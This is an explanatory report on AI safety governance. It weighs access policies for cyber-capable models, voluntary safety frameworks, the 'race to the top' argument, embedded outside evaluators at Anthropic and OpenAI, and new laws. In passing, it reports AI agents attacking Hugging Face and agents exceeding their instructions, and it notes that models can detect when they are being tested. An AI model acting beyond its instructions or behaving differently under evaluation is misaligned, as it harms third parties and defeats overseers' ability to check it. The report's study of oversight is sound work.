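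Developers could also reduce this dependence without publishing weights. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually run large security projects such as Glasswing. That body could make access decisions fairer and still exclude attackers, although defenders would then depend on it instead.

Open weights also let researchers examine a model's internal workings and test it without permission, an advantage over models whose developers choose the testers. But the weights do not reveal everything about how the developer made the model. In Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, the researcher Landay warns organisations to be cautious about models whose origins they cannot fully examine. If outsiders find a dangerous fault, the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone replace the old one.

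### Applying the eight tests

For this claim, test 5 is whether having more users adds protection that having fewer would not. "General access" here means giving all customers a hosted model with its full hacking abilities. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic does this with its strongest models.

| Test | Vetted defenders | General access | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Outcome and failure level stated in advance | Partly: Anthropic promised to report repairs, but set no failure level | No | No |
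| 2. New users and non-users counted | No: developers count flaws, not victims | No | No |
| 3. Compared with the best alternative | No: nobody has measured the effect of a smaller or larger group | No | No |
| 4. Could detect rare or slow harm | Partly: monitoring helps, but attackers can hide for months | Partly | Poorly: nobody can monitor private copies |
| 5. More users add protection | Yes for maintainers, less for other searchers | Mostly no while patching is the slowest step | Partly: they reach defenders who cannot get or accept vetted access |
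| 6. Outsiders can see the data and publish | Partly: Anthropic has a public ledger, but its partners report little about repairs | Partly | Partly: outsiders can study the model, but not its use |
| 7. Someone can stop the product, and has | Partly: developers can end access, but have shown little of how they use this power | Yes: Anthropic has paused general releases | No |
| 8. The company bears the cost | Partly: it may lose customers, but victims pay for most attacks | Partly | Hardly at all |

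OpenAI and Anthropic also have a commercial interest in the defender argument because they sell the tools. Gartner, a research company, forecast that spending on AI cybersecurity would almost double in 2026, to $51.3 billion. The developers' commercial interest is a reason to ask for numbers on repairs and attacks as well as discoveries.

The claim that giving vetted defenders access reduces total harm has not been shown, though it has the best evidence of the three. Mozilla's repair of hundreds of flaws in Firefox supports a narrower claim, that access helps maintainers fix their own software. The evidence does not include a measure of the attacks prevented, weighed against misuse by approved users and outages from hurried patches.

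The claim for *general access* is also *not shown*, and it fails test 5. Most new users could search for flaws in other people's software but not repair them, while attackers would get the same help. The verdict could change if AI made patching flaws as fast as searching for them. The verdict doesn't apply to safer uses, such as checking for scams or repairing one's own code. Restricted public models may be enough for those.

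The claim is also *not shown* for *open weights*. Because it fails test 7, the developer needs most of the evidence before release. At a minimum, the developer should test how dangerous the model becomes after someone has tried to remove its safeguards, and compare the result with the danger from models attackers can already download.

Anthropic could use its free scans of open-source projects to test the claim for vetted defenders. If it had more applicants than it could scan at once, it could choose at random which projects to help first, then compare the share of flaws that attackers exploited in each group. At the recent exploitation rate of 1.3 percent, researchers would need roughly 3,600 flaws in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop by half, and more if flaws in the same project tend to have the same outcome. Glasswing's partners found many times that number of flaws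 in four months.

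## AI developers: voluntary safety rules

The leading AI developers have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities and to hold back any model whose risks they cannot control. These promises have changed some of the developers' decisions, but nobody has shown that the promises make AI safe enough without outside limits. In 2026 outside evaluators began working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, so the public has a better chance of learning whether the companies keep their promises, although the companies can still remove much of the evidence from what the evaluators publish.

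Most developers, including OpenAI, make only the weak form of the self-governance claim, which leaves room for regulation. But *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI and treats voluntary commitments as the weakest, and also as the one that in practice governs the most capable systems.

### What the companies have promised

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to have experts test their models before release, protect the models' weights from theft, and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. Nine more companies joined later.

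At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more specific promise. Each would publish a safety framework setting out which risks it considered intolerable, and would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses the frameworks that twelve companies had published by then.

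Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023. Its members share information about threats and publish guidance on testing. INPO inspects and grades nuclear plants, but the Forum's founders did not set it up to inspect or grade its members.

The newest promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

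### How a safety framework works

An AI company's safety framework is a set of if-then rules. The company lists abilities that could cause a catastrophe, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and tests its models for them. A *capability threshold* is the level of ability at which the company must add a particular safeguard. If it can't, it should stop developing or releasing the model.

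Ideally, the company first decides how much risk it will accept, then derives the threshold and the safeguard from that limit. Suppose it will accept a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its model helps somebody kill 1,000 people. It might calculate that a model that can plan half of a set of laboratory tasks would exceed this limit unless filters block 99.9 percent of dangerous requests. An outsider could then check the test score, the filters and the reasoning that connects them. Without the limit, as Stelling and colleagues explain, a company decides what risk is acceptable by choosing its safeguards, and nobody can see if it later accepts more risk.

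Frameworks do influence decisions. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons, so it added stronger filters and tighter security. OpenAI's framework contributed to its slowdown in August 2026.

The company that writes a framework usually also runs the tests, decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, and can rewrite the rules. Anthropic's policy requires its board to approve changes, which checks the managers but not the company. Many frameworks are unclear about who makes the final decision or can veto it.

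### The race to the top

Anthropic has long argued that a careful company at the frontier of AI can start a "race to the top". If the company adopts a good safety practice and still succeeds, competitors can no longer dismiss the practice as impractical, and they may have to copy it to attract researchers and customers. The argument has some basis, since Anthropic's reputation for safety reassures corporate buyers, according to Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*.

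A careful company that enters the field is also one more developer of dangerous technology. Suppose three developers each have a 3 percent chance per year of causing a disaster, or about 9 percent in total. A fourth company with a 1 percent risk raises the total to about 10 percent. Its entry makes the world safer only if its example leads the others to cut their risk by more than a ninth, from 3 percent each to less than about 2.7 percent. The necessary cut is larger if the new competition makes the others hurry, and smaller if the careful company replaces some of their work.

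If the argument is right, competitors should copy a practice without waiting for a law or a scandal, make their versions about as strong as the original, and keep following them when that becomes expensive. Total risk should also be lower than if the careful company had stayed out, which is much harder to establish.

Competitors have copied Anthropic's practice of publishing a safety framework. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. No law then required these documents, but governments were asking for something similar, and most of the other companies published theirs only after the Seoul summit.

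In the best recent example, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees, and Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI on 12 September. The programme OpenAI announced in November fell short of that pledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reached this conclusion but welcomed the programme because nobody had forced OpenAI to create it. Anthropic's example may not have been the only reason for OpenAI's pledge, since both companies made their pledges after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

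There is also evidence that competition can weaken safety rules. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had made their frameworks weaker or less specific without clearly explaining why. Several companies measure their own risk relative to their competitors'. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. As with publishing open weights, this is defensible in a single case. But if every company has such a clause, the least careful one can lower the standard for all of them.

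In February 2026 Anthropic itself retreated from its commitment to pause if its safeguards could not keep up with its models. Its new policy made a pause depend partly on what its competitors were doing. The company argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace. This is close to the opposite of the original argument, in which the careful company sets the standard, though it may be true. In November Anthropic did delay training on its own, so it is still willing to act first despite competition.

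### Scores for commitments and frameworks

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on their commitments, using what the companies had publicly disclosed. The average score was 52 percent, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83 percent. The average for protecting model weights was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero means a company had disclosed nothing useful, not that its security was bad, and companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret.

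Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the twelve safety frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. They also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice found in any framework on every criterion:

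| Part of the framework | Median company | Best existing practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

This is some evidence against a race to the top, since even the leader could have gained 20 points by copying its competitors. The gap was widest in governance. Governance measures such as appointing a risk officer or involving internal auditors need no new science, so they should be among the easiest to copy, yet seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Scores from one year can't show whether the gap is closing, but repeating the exercise each year with the same criteria would be a fairly easy way to test Anthropic's argument.

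Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Most scored near zero on plans to look for unidentified risks. Many promises, including promises to pause development, contained phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", which make a promise hard to break.

These scores measure companies' documents, not their safety. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may not do what its framework describes, and that they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A company could therefore triple its score by copying paragraphs into its framework, while a careful company that writes little would score badly. They also chose a demanding standard, which Siméon Campos of SaferAI had helped to write, and a different standard would give different percentages.

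Nobody has tested whether companies with better scores have fewer serious incidents. Such a test would be hard with only twelve companies, because even a correlation of 0.5 between scores and incidents could easily be due to chance. Responsible Care is also a reason for caution, since auditors checked members' procedures after 2005 without any measurable effect on emissions.

Outsiders can still use the frameworks to catch a company breaking its own rules, but only if the rules are specific, and the low scores are good evidence that most are not. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are more useful to the companies' staff than to anyone trying to hold the companies to account.

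### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested nearly finished models, on the developer's terms. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from contracts that required evaluators to get the company's written approval before publishing. OpenAI said it checked for confidential information and factual errors, and it let evaluators publish several reports. But readers could not know what it had held back. The same was true of the Bureau of Mines' research on leaded gasoline, which Ethyl had the right to approve before publication.

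Testing finished models also comes too late for some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests whether AI models deceive or work against their developers, adds that many risks depend as much on the developer's monitoring and procedures as on the model. Models can also often detect when they are being tested.

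In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun to give employee-level access to six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models (Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026)). They have company laptops and can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require them to remove information in set categories, and it decides what belongs in those categories, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Examples include customer data, legal advice and details of model design (Сизов, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026)). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

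METR had already started work at Anthropic in August. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up the company's research. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

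That is a legitimate reason, and arguably a safety reason too. But METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement on the points where another expert might disagree. METR did publish a list of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public from this report, so the report doesn't show how the narrower terms announced in October will work.

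Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that its building also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take back any authority it gives METR.

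The objection about staff is weaker than it looks. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about 28 weeks of one person's work, compared with about 40 for an INPO inspection of a nuclear site. METR spent that time on a single question, however, although INPO's inspectors know much better what a safe plant looks like. METR took no payment from Anthropic and was willing to publicise the redactions, which both count in favour of its independence. Gyges is right about authority. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks, but Anthropic can send METR's staff away, which a bank cannot do to its examiners.

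OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire, which studies the inside of neural networks, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers find faults. The published terms for the other two differ in important ways from METR's terms at Anthropic:

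| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and length | Six people, with continuing access | Six people for four months | A six-week pilot |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| What the company may have removed | Information in set categories | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
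| May the evaluator describe the limits? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious gap, because OpenAI's staff found the failures of July 2026 in a model that the public could not use. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least some people outside management will see them.

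Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work essential. One limit is that Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial with that employee.

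Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots, and objected that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September the company had said it also wanted time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. Such a delay is reasonable for a fault that attackers could exploit, provided there is a deadline.

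### The dismissal of three researchers

The limits on conversations matter more because of a dispute at OpenAI the month before. On 9 October 2026, the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three researchers had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the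 dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without the investigation's evidence. A company must be able to punish employees who leak its secrets, and these employees could have broken a sensible rule even if they meant well. But whichever account is true, the dismissals could discourage others from talking to evaluators, because employees who aren't sure what they may say will probably say less. OpenAI could reduce the damage by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell evaluators, and by letting its board's safety committee or another independent body review the case.

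### What the law now backs

California and the European Union have turned some of these promises into legal duties. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that also covers models they use only internally. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The law lets companies change their frameworks if they publish the new version and their reasons. It also protects certain employees who warn the authorities or their own managers about catastrophic risks, but it doesn't protect outside evaluators such as METR.

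Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks. They can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum European fine is $600 million, or 600 times the Californian fine for one violation. The Californian law may also encourage companies to write vaguer rules, since it penalizes them for breaking their own rules and vaguer ones carry less legal risk. The European approach is less vulnerable to this because the criteria come from outside the company.

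Neither law requires a developer to give evaluators the access that METR has at Anthropic. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support such evaluators, including their funding and independence.

### Comparison with chemicals and nuclear power

| | Responsible Care | INPO | AI developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | The trade association | The institute, alongside federal rules | Each company, within some legal requirements |
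| Measurable standard | None for pollution | A grade from 1 to 5 for each site | Some capability thresholds, but few limits on risk |
| Outside inspection | None required until 2005 | About 20 people every two years | Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI, with different access |
| Who learns the results | Mainly the company and the association | The industry's chief executives | The public gets conclusions but often not the evidence |
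| Pressure from other companies | Weak | Strong | Weak: they copy one another but do not inspect one another |
| Strongest sanction | Expulsion, unused in the first decade | Suspension, with a regulator that can close the plant | Bad publicity, and fines in some places |

The AI arrangements are already better than early Responsible Care, because outsiders have begun to examine two of the companies from the inside and can publish their conclusions. The arrangements are also more open than INPO, which keeps its grades secret. If METR found a decline at Anthropic like the one at Peach Bottom, it could publish that finding as long as it left out the protected details.

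The AI industry has no body with INPO's authority. Rost uses a common definition of accountability with three parts: outsiders can observe what a company does, someone can make it justify its conduct, and someone can impose consequences. The evaluators mainly provide the first. If METR found a serious danger and Anthropic ignored it, METR could publish its conclusion but could not stop the training.

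INPO-style peer inspection would also be harder to arrange, because AI companies compete much more than nuclear companies do. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic would learn secrets worth billions of dollars. That is a good reason to use independent evaluators instead, but competitors would then have less influence over a company that ignores the findings.

### Applying the eight tests

For these claims, test 5 is whether each additional company that joins adds protection.

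| Test | Companies' own rules keep AI safe enough | Race to the top |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Outcome and failure level stated in advance | Partly: thresholds exist, but limits on risk are vague | No |
| 2. New users and non-users counted | No: frameworks consider harm to the public, but nobody measures the total | No: nobody has counted the risk that an extra competitor adds |
| 3. Compared with the best alternative | No: nobody has compared them with binding rules | No: nobody knows what would have happened without Anthropic |
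| 4. Could detect rare or slow harm | Poorly: most frameworks barely cover unknown risks | No |
| 5. More companies add protection | Partly: they share information, but one careless company can undermine the rest | Partly: competitors copy practices, often in a weaker form |
| 6. Outsiders can see the data and publish | Partly: evaluators can publish, but with redactions | Partly: anyone can compare the published frameworks |
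| 7. Someone can stop the product, and has | Partly: companies have paused their own models, but evaluators cannot | No: a careful company cannot stop a careless one |
| 8. The company bears the cost | Partly: it risks fines and lost sales, but could not pay for a catastrophe | Partly, for the same reason |

The claim that voluntary rules keep AI safe enough is *not shown*. There is good evidence for the narrower claim that the rules sometimes lead companies to add safeguards or slow down. But the companies decide when that happens, and the harm from a catastrophe would fall mostly on other people. The rules have also failed to prevent incidents. According to Сизов, new cases of AI agents exceeding their instructions came to light every week or two from late August to mid-October 2026. They count against the claim but don't contradict it, because there might have been more of them without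 the rules.

The claim of a race to the top is also *not shown*. Companies do copy one another, and OpenAI probably would not have admitted four outside evaluators so soon if Anthropic had not gone first. But the copies are often weaker, and both companies have made some of their promises depend on what competitors do.

Evaluators could provide much better evidence about the first claim. They could list every specific promise in a company's framework, pick 60 at random and check whether the company had kept each one. If they found no violations, they could conclude with 95 percent confidence, using the rule of three, that the company had broken no more than about 5 percent of the promises on the list. They could publish that result without revealing any secrets. If a framework contained too few checkable promises for this test, that would itself be a weakness.
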